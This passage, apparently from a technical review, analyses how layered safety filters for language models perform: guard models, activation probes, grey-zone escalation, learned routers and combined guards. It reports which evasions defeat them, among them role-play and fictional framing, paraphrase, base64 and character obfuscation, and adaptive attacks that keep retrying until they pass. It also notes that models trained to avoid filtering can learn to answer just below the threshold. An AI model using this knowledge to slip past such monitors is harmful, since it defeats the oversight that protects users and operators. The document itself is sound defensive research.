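Young also found that at least seven of the ten models failed on the same 291 prompts, about a fifth of the total, most of them role-play or research-framed requests. A second guard model would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes on these. A larger model from the same family was no safer a choice, as LlamaGuard-3-8B had lower overall accuracy than the 1B version (48.4% against 59.9%). The two seem to differ mainly in strictness, since the 1B version caught 58% of harmful prompts, against 22% for the 8B version, but handled only 64% of harmless prompts correctly, against 97%.

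Activation probes can do even worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but caught only 0% to 43% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of harmful requests.

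The probes missed those requests purely because of dataset shift. The requests came from a different collection than the training data, and nobody had disguised them for the test. The training sets were also small, with at most 500 prompts sampled from each dataset. A company that trained a probe on varied data might see a much smaller drop in performance.

### What the detectors respond to

To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues first trained a simple statistical model on counts of words and short phrases. It was usually more than 95% accurate on prompts from the same datasets, close to the probes' accuracy, so high accuracy on those prompts doesn't require understanding harm.

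Next, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless and kept the sentence structure. For example, a request for instructions to make a bomb became a request for instructions to make bread. The probes correctly classified these new requests as harmless only 8% to 37% of the time.

In the last test, a paraphrase control, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the cleaned requests from AdvBench and HarmBench while keeping their harmless meaning. Accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%, depending on the model and dataset. The meaning was supposed to stay constant, so the change in phrasing alone had switched most of the verdicts from "harmful" to "harmless".

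This experiment tests paraphrase, but it measures only false alarms. The researchers didn't reword the harmful originals, so it doesn't show how many harmful paraphrases a probe would miss. A detector that depends this much on phrasing will probably miss many. It could still do better on harmful text than the control suggests, because some paraphrases would keep alarming words, and the probes also responded to those. The false-positive rate on harmless questions containing such words was 40% to 80%.

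The protected models did much better when asked directly whether each prompt was safe. Three of them correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones in two other datasets. The models therefore had the information needed for a correct verdict, but the probe had failed to extract it. This is encouraging for a filter that uses a probe first and a language model second, provided the probe's score is high enough to trigger the second check.

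In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built a different kind of detector, a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters. They read through a selection of its mistakes, which point to similar weaknesses. Several of the harmful prompts it missed were set inside elaborate stories or gave the model a fictional role to play. The researchers suggest that long, sophisticated stories dilute the signs of harm. Other missed prompts used indirect wording with no openly harmful terms, or asked for persuasive misinformation as though it were an ordinary writing job. The classifier also flagged harmless remarks that contained words such as "punish".

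These are selected examples without counts or scores, so they show that such misses happen but not how often. Some of the apparent misses also had arguable labels, including a request for the driving licence number of a character from *The Lord of the Rings*.

A detector can be trained to recognise the disguise as well as the harm. GLiGuard, for example, can also label a prompt with any of eleven attack strategies, including role-play, hypothetical framing and subtle rephrasing. When Zaratiana and colleagues let any detected strategy trigger a block, the average F1 score on five prompt benchmarks rose from 87.0 to 87.2, but the score on OpenAI's moderation set fell by 2.7 points. They attribute the small average gain to the main classifier already flagging most of the attacks. The benchmarks may contain few disguises good enough to test the idea.

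A familiar disguise can even make a harmful request easier to detect. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post from the AI safety organisation CeSIA, presents BELLS, a benchmark with 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 variants, which cover encodings such as base64, narrative framings, and rewordings generated by a language model. The team tested specialised detection products and general-purpose language models in January and February 2025.

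Some of the products flagged any request inside a known jailbreak template, even one for a hot chocolate recipe, but let the same kind of harmful question through when it was asked plainly. One product, LLM Guard, did well against narrative framings and generated rewordings but caught none of the prompts encoded in base64. Its score evidently depended on whether a disguise resembled its training data. Rewording can therefore raise or lower a score, and a new kind of disguise is more likely to lower it.

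General-purpose models told only to classify the prompt as harmful or benign beat all the specialised products on the benchmark's combined score. Half of that score depends on false alarms, so the general models didn't win merely by flagging more prompts. But the test covered only a handful of products, and some were designed to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful content in general. The models and products are also well over a year old.

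### Why some filter caught nearly every attack

Given this background, Xin and colleagues' main finding is surprising. Nearly every attack technique they tried could be detected by at least one of their six filters.

The "at least one of six" standard is easy to meet here because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, flagged every prompt in the test, harmful or harmless. Blocking whatever any filter flagged would therefore have made the service unusable. But the finding holds without PromptGuard. When o3 checked both the prompt and the answer, it let through at most 9% of the harmful samples for any combination of attack and target model. It also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, but these covered the same topics as the harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

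The result is compatible with Young's for several reasons. Young tested only guard models, whereas the best filter in Xin and colleagues' tests was a general reasoning model. Xin and colleagues also took their harmful requests from public benchmarks, on which most of the better guard models did well in Young's tests too. Finally, most of the attacks were designed to overcome a model's training to refuse rather than evade a filter, and they often produce conspicuous text. Xin and colleagues observe that attacks with natural-sounding prompts do better against the filters.

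The difference between filters supports a two-stage design. LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds per sample and o3 took about seven, so o3 is a plausible second check but too slow to be a practical primary detector.

Xin and colleagues also ran a small test in which the attack could adapt to the filter. An automated attack on one model succeeded 97.6% of the time with no filter, and 28.4% of the time when they added OpenAI's moderation filter without changing the attack. They then let the attack continue until the model's answer also passed the filter. Its success rate rose to 88.3%, and the average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. The test covered only one attack, one target and one filter, but it suggests that tests with fixed attacks can greatly overstate how well a filter works against someone who keeps trying.

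### How far below the threshold

All six studies count verdicts, so they give only indirect evidence of how missed rewordings score. For guard models, most of that evidence suggests that they score far below the threshold.

Liu and colleagues found that several guard models were overconfident, mostly giving scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. Suppose a guard model scores only 20% of new harmful prompts between those values and misses 66% of them, about as many as Qwen3Guard missed in Young's test. Even if every prompt scored in that range were a miss, the remaining misses, 46% of all the prompts, would have to score below 0.1. At least about 70% of the misses would then be confident misses, with scores below any grey zone that starts at 0.1 or higher. Majhi and colleagues measured a similar figure, 72%, for GuardChain on unfamiliar attacks, though their primary detector was of a different kind.

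The 20% is an assumption. A guard model may be less confident on strange prompts than on familiar ones, and a well-calibrated model would be. But a model that is right on 34% of prompts with an average confidence of 90% has a calibration error of at least 56 percentage points, and these studies don't rule out an error that large. Zaratiana and colleagues saw overconfident predictions in early versions of GLiGuard and added a training term to discourage them, but they don't report the final model's calibration.

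Young also varied the instructions that accompany each prompt. Across seven templates, Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard's narrow range at best suggests that not many of its misses were just under the threshold, since a change of template should have pushed some of those over it. Accuracy would also stay level if equal numbers of verdicts flipped in each direction. ShieldGemma-2B's wide range suggests that many of its scores are close to the threshold.

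Attackers who search for a wording that passes may produce the opposite pattern. Maljkovic and colleagues ran a second attack on HyPE, this time with full access to the detector. The attack rewards a candidate prompt for similarity to a harmful target and penalises it for lying outside the detector's safe region, but does not reward it for being deeper inside. This search should tend to end close to the boundary, where a grey zone would catch the prompt.

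As the attack put more weight on evasion, HyPE's recall fell from 99% to 12%, and the prompts lost most of their harmful meaning. The researchers take this to mean that an attacker has to give up harm to escape detection. However, the prompts in this attack were strings of mostly disconnected words, and a fluent paraphrase may evade detection without losing as much of its harmful meaning. The advantage for a grey zone may not last either, because a prompt just under the threshold still gets a refusal from the second check, and the search continues until it finds one that scores lower or fools both stages.

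Recalibrating the detector wouldn't help the filter catch the confident misses. Dividing the logits by three raises a paraphrase's score from 0.05 to 0.27, along with the score of every harmless request that started at 0.05. To catch the paraphrase, the filter must still escalate every harmless request that scores at least as high. The most useful measurement would therefore be the share of harmless traffic that outscores a typical paraphrase. If that share is 2%, a wider grey zone can include a paraphrase that scores 0.05 while adding few second checks, but if it is 40%, the second check would have to examine nearly half of all requests.

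## Benchmark experiments on the width of the grey zone

A developer can measure how many attacks a grey zone catches by running the same prompts through a filter with and without its second check, then repeating the test with a wider zone. Majhi and colleagues ran both tests on the GuardChain filter, whose grey zone extends from 0.35 to 0.65.

### GuardChain and its three test sets

GuardChain starts with a pattern filter, which stops prompts containing text typical of attempts to override a model's instructions or slip in computer commands. The primary detector, a word-frequency classifier made up of many decision trees, scores the remaining prompts based on which words and short character sequences they contain and how rare those are. If a score is within 0.15 of 0.5, the prompt goes to the second check, a neural language model with 130 million parameters. The 0.15 is the margin, and increasing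 it widens the grey zone.

Majhi and colleagues built three sets of prompts from nine public collections. For the familiar set, they mixed the collections and split them at random, so the training and test prompts come from the same sources. For the held-out set, they trained the primary detector on four collections and tested it on prompts from the other five. For the obfuscated set, a program replaced letters with digits, altered individual characters or inserted unusual Unicode symbols.

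None of these is a controlled paraphrase test. The held-out set comes closest, because its wording and framing are new to the detector, but its requests also differ in subject.

The held-out set may even change the framing in the opposite direction from a creative paraphrase. The four training collections include jailbreaks that people shared online and prompts that a program generated. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, three of the five held-out collections, consist largely of blunt requests. A detector that had learned to spot disguises therefore had to recognise many undisguised requests, whereas a creative paraphrase adds a disguise that the detector hasn't seen.

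A smaller experiment did involve reframing. The researchers used fixed templates to turn 500 attacks into five-turn conversations, with an academic framing in the first turn, a fictional one in the third and the original attack, word for word, in the last. The decision trees flagged every conversation, usually by the second turn. A simpler linear classifier flagged 96% of them, but in 71% of the conversations it reacted only to the last turn. The researchers acknowledge that fixed templates make the framing easier to detect. The test also had no harmless conversations, so the decision trees might flag a student's academic question just as readily.

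### What the second check recovered

The held-out set contains 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. GuardChain escalated 20.3% of them, or about 669 prompts.

| Filter | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter and primary detector | 2,307 | 3 | 0.435 |
| The same, with the second check | 1,910 | 7 | 0.573 |
| Neural model on every prompt | about 80 | 42 | 0.981 |
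| Blocking everything | 0 | 100 | 0.985 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of blocked prompts that really were attacks. In counts, it is:

F1 = 2 × attacks blocked / (2 × attacks blocked + attacks missed + harmless prompts blocked)

The second check raised recall from 28% to 40%. The pattern filter hardly mattered here, since it blocked only one of the 3,196 attacks.

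F1 is a poor measure for this test set because 97% of the prompts are attacks. A filter that blocks everything gets a higher F1 than any of the others. The neural model alone has a far higher F1 than GuardChain, but it blocked 42% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse about 420,000 of the publisher's 999,000 harmless requests.

Escalation in GuardChain added 12 percentage points of recall and 4 points of false positives. At the publisher's mix of traffic, with 1,000 spoiler requests among a million, it would catch 124 more spoiler requests and raise about 40,000 more false alarms. However, the 4-point increase comes from only four prompts, and a count of 7 false positives in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%.

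These 100 prompts, all from JailbreakBench, are probably much harder than ordinary traffic. On the familiar set, the neural model's precision and recall imply that it blocked only about 4% of harmless prompts. WildGuard's results on the held-out set imply about 40 false alarms among the same 100, close to the neural model's 42.

At least one of the comparisons with ready-made guard models looks wrong. Majhi and colleagues give Llama-Guard-3-1B an F1 of zero on all three test sets and explain that its harm categories don't cover jailbreak phrasing. That explanation can't easily account for the zero on the held-out set, where many prompts ask for something harmful in plain words. The same model caught 58% of harmful prompts in Young's test. It seems more likely that the researchers ran the model incorrectly or misread its answers, although they say there was no such error.

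Escalation saved money but took longer than running the neural model alone. GuardChain took 42.8 milliseconds per prompt on the held-out set, against 24.3 for the neural model, because the decision trees on an ordinary processor were slower than the neural model on a graphics processor. Majhi and colleagues estimate that GuardChain costs $3.58 per million requests, against $6.80 for the neural model. For escalated prompts, they appear to count only the cost of the neural model, although the primary detector has to score each prompt first. Including the cost of both models raises the estimate to about $4.15.

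### How many attacks bypassed the zone

At most 1,910 attacks, or 59.8% of the total, can have scored low enough to bypass the grey zone. Majhi and colleagues give the figure as 2,307 (72.2%), but that is the number of attacks the filter missed without its second check. The second check recovered 397 of these, so those 397 must have been in the grey zone.

The number of escalated prompts also gives a lower limit on confident misses. The second check examined about 669 prompts and caught at least 397 attacks, so it missed at most 272. At least 1,638 of the final misses therefore never reached it. Confident misses made up 51% to 60% of all attacks, and 71% to 83% of the attacks that the first two stages missed.

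The true figure is probably near the top of that range. The neural model caught 97.5% of attacks when it examined the whole set. If it did as well inside the grey zone, it missed about 15 of the attacks it received, and about 1,895 attacks (59%) bypassed it.

By the recall formula, GuardChain's recall could not have exceeded 49% even with a perfect second check. The corrected figure is still high enough that the width of the zone matters more than the quality of the second check, at least for a word-frequency detector facing unfamiliar prompts.

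### Wider and narrower margins

F1 on the held-out set was 0.478 with a margin of 0.05 and 0.573 with a margin of 0.15. These scores imply that the filter caught about 1,005 attacks with the narrower zone and 1,286 with the wider one, against 889 with no second check. The first 0.05 of margin added about 115 attacks, and each further 0.05 added an average of about 140. The gain had not begun to level off at 0.15, but the paper reports no wider setting for these attacks.

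The width of the grey zone made almost no difference on the other two sets. F1 went from 0.911 to 0.912 on familiar prompts and from 0.943 to 0.941 on obfuscated ones. Even at the wider setting, only 1.9% of familiar prompts reached the second check, and most of the remaining errors came from elsewhere.

On familiar prompts, the primary detector alone had an F1 of 0.968, which fell to 0.909 when the pattern filter ran first. The filter made the final decision on 1,051 of the 5,924 prompts. The paper doesn't break down errors by stage, but if the filter only blocks prompts, it can't have caused more harmful prompts to be missed, so the fall must come from its false alarms. An F1 of 0.909 then means about 480 to 630 false alarms among 2,756 harmless prompts, compared with 68 for the primary detector alone.

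The second check couldn't correct these errors because it never received those prompts, and adding it raised F1 only to 0.911. A developer who puts a crude filter in front of a grey zone needs to measure that filter's false alarms separately or let the second check override it.

The same margin can also produce very different escalation rates on different tasks. When Majhi and colleagues applied GuardChain to a set of comments of which only 8% were toxic, a margin of 0.15 escalated 99.5% of all the comments. The best blocking threshold for that task was 0.15, and a zone extending 0.15 to either side covers every score from 0 to 0.30, where nearly all the comments lay. (The paper's general formula centres the zone on 0.5, but its explanation of this result centres it on the task's own threshold.) Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 only from 0.773 to 0.797.

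An appendix reports tests of margins up to 0.35, but only on obfuscated text. It includes a second version of the filter that uses a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, as its primary detector.

| Margin | Grey zone | F1, decision trees | Escalated | F1, SVM | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.346 | 3.6% | 0.492 | 6.1% |
| 0.15 | 0.35–0.65 | 0.429 | 11.3% | 0.590 | 19.3% |
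| 0.25 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.514 | 20.0% | 0.717 | 35.9% |
| 0.35 | 0.15–0.85 | 0.645 | 34.4% | 0.825 | 54.6% |

Precision stayed around 90% throughout, so nearly all of the improvement came from recall. Recall rose from about 21% to 49% with the decision trees and from 34% to 74% with the SVM. Even with the widest zone, the decision-tree version missed half of the attacks. Most of those must have scored below 0.15, because the neural model catches 94% of obfuscated attacks when it checks all of them.

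The SVM was a better first stage than the decision trees for this material, even when they escalated nearly the same share of prompts. F1 was 0.649 when the SVM escalated 26.5% and 0.578 when the decision trees escalated 26.3%. The decision trees were slightly more accurate on familiar prompts, but as in Zellinger and Thomson's mathematics cascades, accuracy alone was a poor guide to which model should go first.

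More than half of the prompts in this set are attacks, so these escalation rates don't predict the load on a live service. A wide zone might escalate a much smaller share of ordinary traffic, or a much larger one if harmless requests tend to score between 0.15 and 0.35.

### Which training data the appendix used

The F1 of 0.429 at a margin of 0.15 conflicts with the main results, where F1 is 0.942 for the same margin on the same kind of text. The discrepancy is already present before escalation, because the primary detector's scores differ just as sharply.

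| Test set | F1 in the main results | F1 in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| Held-out sources | 0.412 | 0.991 |
| Obfuscated text | 0.948 | 0.346 |

The appendix most likely used a single detector, trained on the familiar set, for all three tests. The familiar set mixes all nine collections, including the five that should be excluded from training for the held-out test, which would explain the jump to 0.991. It contains no deliberately obfuscated text, which would explain the fall to 0.346. The main results probably come from detectors trained separately for each test. The paper lists a separately tuned threshold for obfuscated text, which supports this reading, but it doesn't state that the detectors were separate, and its description of the obfuscated test says that training used the familiar set.

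Two other models in the paper show how much exposure to the five collections matters. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, had an F1 of 0.795 on the held-out set in the main results and 0.997 after training on the familiar set. DeBERTa-v3, another language model, scored 0.645 and 0.969.

This casts doubt on the second check as well. Majhi and colleagues used one trained version of their neural model for every test and don't say whether its training excluded the five collections. Its F1 of 0.981 resembles the scores of models that had learned from those collections. If the neural model had also learned from them, the 397 recovered attacks overstate what a second check would recover from attacks new to both stages. Gemma-2-2B caught only 66.5% of the held-out attacks when it hadn't trained on their sources.

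For obfuscated text, training data seems to matter more than the width of the grey zone. Widening the zone from 0.05 to 0.35 raised F1 from 0.346 to 0.645 and sent a third of the prompts to the neural model. A primary detector that had apparently been trained on obfuscated examples reached an F1 of 0.948 with no second check. Such training works less well for creative paraphrase, because developers can generate swapped characters automatically but can't list in advance the framings people will invent.

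### Routers that learn when to escalate

A learned router, unlike a fixed margin, can use more than the score to decide which prompts to escalate. Majhi and colleagues built one from 200 decision trees. Its inputs are the primary detector's score and five simple properties of the text: length, word count, average word length, share of special characters and amount of repetition. They trained it on familiar prompts and chose its cutoff to maximise accuracy minus 0.05 times the escalation rate, so twenty escalations count as much as one error. They compared it with a fixed margin of 0.10.

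On familiar prompts, the router reached an F1 of 0.980 while escalating 1.1% of prompts, and the fixed margin reached 0.971. On the five supposedly held-out collections, the router scored 0.993 and the fixed margin 0.992. But these scores come from the appendix's version of the test, in which the primary detector already scored 0.991, so they don't show that a router helps with unfamiliar attacks.

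On obfuscated text, the router did worse than the fixed margin, with an F1 of 0.314 against 0.387. It escalated only 0.4% of the prompts, while the fixed margin escalated 7.3%. The primary detector's confident scores were usually right during training, so the router learned to escalate them rarely. On obfuscated prompts, the detector gave confident scores that were wrong. The share of special characters could have revealed the obfuscation, but the router's training data had no examples linking that share to errors.

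The appendix gives the primary detector alone an F1 of 0.346 on this text, which can't be right because it would mean that escalation lowered F1 by about 0.03, to the router's 0.314. The router escalates only 0.4% of 5,924 prompts, so it changes at most 27 verdicts, enough to lower F1 by about 0.01. The 0.346 is identical to the figure for a margin of 0.05 and probably belongs there, in which case the detector's own F1 would be close to 0.314.

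The router in *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) receives far more information. It reads the activations from which the first-stage model, a small guard model called Llama-Guard-3-1B, produces its verdict. The second stage is Llama-Guard-3-8B or, in a separate experiment, Granite-Guardian-3-8B.

To train the router, the researchers ran both guard models on the public dataset WildGuardMix and marked an example as hard only if the small model was wrong and the large one was right. This label is close to the best escalation rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues derived. The router needs both verdicts only during training. Because hard examples were rare, the researchers had a language model write seven paraphrases of every example and ran both guard models on these too. Removing the paraphrases made the router worse on new data, and adding more helped up to a point.

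On the 1,689 test examples from WildGuardMix, the small model had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. A perfect router, which uses the correct labels to decide which examples to send to the large model, would reach 0.810 while sending only 86 of them (5.09%). It would beat the large model alone because it would keep the small model's verdict wherever only the small model is right.

Lee and colleagues compared the router with a rule that escalates whenever the small model's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, exceeds 0.5 bits. For a two-way verdict, this is equivalent to a grey zone covering probabilities from 0.11 to 0.89. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of hard examples escalated with the share of escalated examples that were hard. Across six datasets, the router averaged 0.496 and the grey zone 0.347. With Granite-Guardian as the larger model, the averages were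 0.527 and 0.365.

A router that scores near 0.5 still makes many mistakes. For example, it scores exactly 0.5 if it finds half of the hard examples and half of what it escalates is hard. Temperature scaling, which spreads out overconfident scores, cut the grey zone's average score from 0.347 to 0.166. The zone's edges stayed fixed, so the scaling probably moved many prompts that the small model had already judged correctly into the zone.

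SafeRoute's router worked fairly well outside its training data. Four of the six datasets came from other sources, and the router beat the grey zone on three of them. It did worse than the grey zone on OpenAI's moderation set with either large model (0.350 against 0.417 with Llama-Guard-3-8B). GuardChain's router may have failed on obfuscated text because six surface measurements carry much less information than a guard model's activations. But SafeRoute wasn't given a comparable test with altered characters, so the two results don't show which design handles unfamiliar prompts better.

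The most relevant result for creative paraphrase comes from HarmBench, where the researchers counted how often the router chose the large model for each of eight jailbreak methods. The router chose it most often for PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, and less often for GCG, which searches for character strings that break a model's refusals. A perfect router would also have chosen it most often for PAP. Persuasive rewording evidently produced many errors that a larger guard model could correct, and the router found at least some of them. However, these are counts rather than rates, and the guard models judged the response along with the prompt, which makes a disguised request easier to recognise.

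A router that reads activations can in principle escalate a prompt that scored 0.02, which an ordinary grey zone would not do. Lee and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They attribute the grey zone's lower score to needless escalations, so the router may do better mainly because it sends fewer prompts to the large model, and only partly because it catches harmful prompts that the first filter confidently scored as safe.

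They also prove that if the router makes the wrong choice for a share q of inputs, the system's average loss exceeds that of a perfect router by at most M × √q, where M measures how much the two guard models' losses typically differ. Because of the square root, cutting routing errors from 4% to 1% only halves this limit. Routing errors may be hard to reduce, since the router gets no information from the large model. When the researchers added the large model's activations as an input, accuracy improved, but the system became slower than running the large model on everything.

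### Training the protected model to avoid the threshold

Another way to reduce borderline cases is to change the text the filter judges. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) train the protected model to write answers that score far from the blocking threshold. They first released this method, which they call Boundary Guidance, in October 2025. It applies to filters on the model's answers and does not change how a user's reworded request scores.

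Developers often train a model to avoid being filtered, which can teach it to write answers that score just below the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Ball and Haupt add a reward for distance from the threshold instead. If t is the filter's score for an answer and u a separate rating of its usefulness, the reward is:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

A clearly harmless answer gets a high reward, and so does a clearly harmful one, because the filter can easily block it. A short theorem justifies this by showing that the system does worst at the threshold if blocking becomes more worthwhile as the score rises, passing becomes less worthwhile, and the two are equally good at the threshold.

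The researchers trained four models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, used Llama Guard 2 as the filter and had GPT-4.1 rate whatever got through. Harmfulness fell in all four models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm rating dropped from 0.19 to 0.04, while helpfulness stayed about the same (2.72 before, 2.75 after). Each result comes from a single training run.

The results depended heavily on the details of the reward. When Ball and Haupt dropped the usefulness rating, the three larger models still improved, but the smallest began refusing almost everything. In another variant, they rewarded more openly harmful answers to harmful prompts, expecting the filter to catch them. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models because the filter missed some. Weaker filters also hurt the results. With ShieldGemma-2B in place of Llama Guard 2, and no usefulness rating, harmfulness fell but helpfulness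 dropped from 2.99 to 2.10.

Combining this method with a grey zone on answers could backfire. An answer that scores 0.02 earns the same reward for distance whether it is harmless or harmful. Training could therefore move a harmful answer from 0.40, where a second check would examine it, to 0.02, where none would. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method may produce more answers on which the filter is confidently wrong. The fall in harmfulness suggests that this was uncommon in their tests, since any such answer would have reached GPT-4.1 and counted as harmful. But they tested only single-stage filters, and an operator who adds a second check would need to measure confident misses again after training.

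## Experiments on what the second check should examine

A second check improves the outcome only when it correctly disagrees with the primary detector. It will often repeat the primary detector's mistakes if both examine the same text and were trained on similar examples. A developer can try to avoid this by pairing different kinds of classifier, giving one of them an input other than the text, or producing new evidence for the second check to judge.

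Researchers have tried all three, mostly with fixed sets of prompts, recorded attacks or existing attack methods, although Cunningham and colleagues also had red-teamers attack a filter that included a probe. Tests without live attackers can show whether two detectors miss the same known inputs, but not how quickly someone facing both would find an input that both miss. In Xin and colleagues' small test, an attack succeeded about three times as often once it could adapt to the filter, so live attackers could make a large difference.

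### Which guards catch what others miss

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) is the broadest comparison of combined defences. Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, kept five attacks that worked well on undefended models, and ran these against guards singly and in groups. Some guards read only the prompt, and others read both the prompt and the answer. A group blocked an attempt if any of its guards did. Each attack got between 5 and 80 attempts at each harmful goal and counted as successful if any attempt worked.

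The table shows how far each pair reduced the success rate, averaged over the five attacks. The last column is a rough benchmark calculated for this report. It is the product of the shares that the two guards let through, which assumes that their misses are unrelated.

| Pair | What the guards read | Better guard alone | Both | If misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and perplexity filter | prompt | 54.0% | 69.6% | 62.8% |
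| PromptGuard and WildGuard | prompt | 79.9% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| LlamaGuard and WildGuard | prompt and answer | 70.8% | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| WildGuard and GuardReasoner | prompt and answer | 70.8% | 81.4% | 90.4% |
| WildGuard and XGuard | prompt and answer | 70.8% | 74.6% | 75.4% |

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as a string of characters produced by a search program. Alone it reduced attack success by only 19.2%, but it added nearly 16 points to PromptGuard, more than the benchmark predicts, so the two evidently catch different attacks. LlamaGuard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner are all language models trained to judge harm, and their pairs fall seven to nine points short of the benchmark, which suggests that they miss many of the same attacks. XGuard added little because it stopped only 15.8% of attacks by itself.

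Placing guards at different points in the pipeline also helped. PromptGuard and a 20-billion-parameter guard, both reading only the prompt, reduced attack success by 82.3%. LlamaGuard and WildGuard, which also read answers, reduced it by 83.7%, and all four together reduced it by 94.6%. However, PromptGuard, WildGuard and the 20-billion-parameter guard reduced it by 94.2% when reading only the prompt, so the choice of guards mattered about as much as their position. Methods that alter the prompt instead of judging it reduced attack success by only 2% to 18% when used alone.

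These gains came with false alarms. Luo and Han tried 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. PromptGuard with WildGuard blocked 1.2% of the prompts, while the four-guard combination blocked 7% to 8%.

Every guard in a group examined every prompt, so the figures are an upper limit for a grey-zone filter, in which the second guard would see only borderline prompts. The averages also provide little evidence about creative paraphrase. One of the five attacks, ReNeLLM, uses a language model to rewrite a request and nest it inside another task. PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion, didn't make the final five because ReNeLLM succeeded more often on undefended models (76% against 52%). A combination of guards could therefore do well on average by stopping machine-made strings while missing many rewritten requests.

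### How an activation probe scores an exchange

An activation probe is a more radical way to get different errors because it reads the protected model's activations instead of the text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues built one for Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

At each token (a word or part of a word), the probe joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list of numbers, aₜ. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

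zₜ = v · aₜ + b

Here v is the list of weights and b is the constant. The probability of harm is 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)), so a score of 0 means a 50% probability.

A single odd token could produce a high score in a harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers trained the probe on the average of the latest 16 scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the probability of harm drops from nearly 100% to about 20%. Windows longer than 16 tokens made the probe worse, perhaps because they dilute short passages of harmful text. In use, the filter replaces the window with a running average that favours recent tokens, so it needs to store only one number.

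Training raises a further problem. The labels apply to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score while the answer is still being written. Suppose two farewell letters in the publisher's assistant begin with the same paragraph about the weather, and only one goes on to name the murderer. Ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% throughout that paragraph, since half of the exchanges that contain it are harmful. The researchers instead weighted the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, toward the most suspicious tokens:

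loss = Σₜ wₜ × ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high scores. If three positions score −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then score the weather paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score when the name appears. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the worst false alarm, which makes sense because a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

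The probe did worst with neither change, better with one and best with both. It also did better the more layers it read. It adds almost no computation, because the protected model has to compute the activations anyway. For example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

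### Averaging a probe with a classifier

The researchers compared the probe with two classifiers that read text, a small one trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of its size. They tested all three on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers who had not contributed to the training data tried to get weapons information. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point in the answer.

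The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the extra-small classifier and slightly more than the small one. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which the WildChat setting wouldn't show because few people there ask about laboratory work. An operator with many biology students among its users would need to check this separately.

Averaging the logits of the probe and the small classifier did substantially better than either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers gave only a modest gain, even though that pair takes more compute to run. Averaging helps more when the detectors' errors are more independent. Suppose the scores for one kind of attack are normally distributed on each of two detectors, with a mean two units above the threshold and a standard deviation of one unit. Either detector alone then misses 2.3% of the attacks. If their errors have a correlation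 of ρ, the averaged score has a standard deviation of √((1 + ρ)/2), so the average misses 2.0% of the attacks at a correlation of 0.9, 1.0% at 0.5 and 0.2% at zero.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between detectors with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two detectors rank the exchanges in the same order of suspicion. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text classifiers. They take this to mean that the probe picks up signals that the text classifiers don't, although all three learned from the same kind of data.

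This is reasonable but indirect evidence. The correlation reflects how the detectors rank all the attempts, including easy ones that every detector caught, and a noisier detector would also lower it. A count of the attacks that both detectors missed would be more direct. The better result for the average is stronger support, since adding a detector that was merely noisy wouldn't have helped so much.

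The researchers chose the weights for each average by testing which ones let the fewest attacks succeed, using the same exchanges they used to report the result. Tuning on test data makes a result look better than it should. The effect is probably small for the average of the probe and the small classifier, because the researchers had only one number to choose and equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

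The recorded attacks may also have favoured the probe because of how they were found. The Anthropic filters that the paper describes before the probe all used separate text classifiers, so the red-teamers had probably been looking for ways around those. Such a search selects attacks that are hard for text classifiers to catch, and there was no comparable search against the probe. Red-teamers who attack a filter that includes a probe might find different weaknesses.

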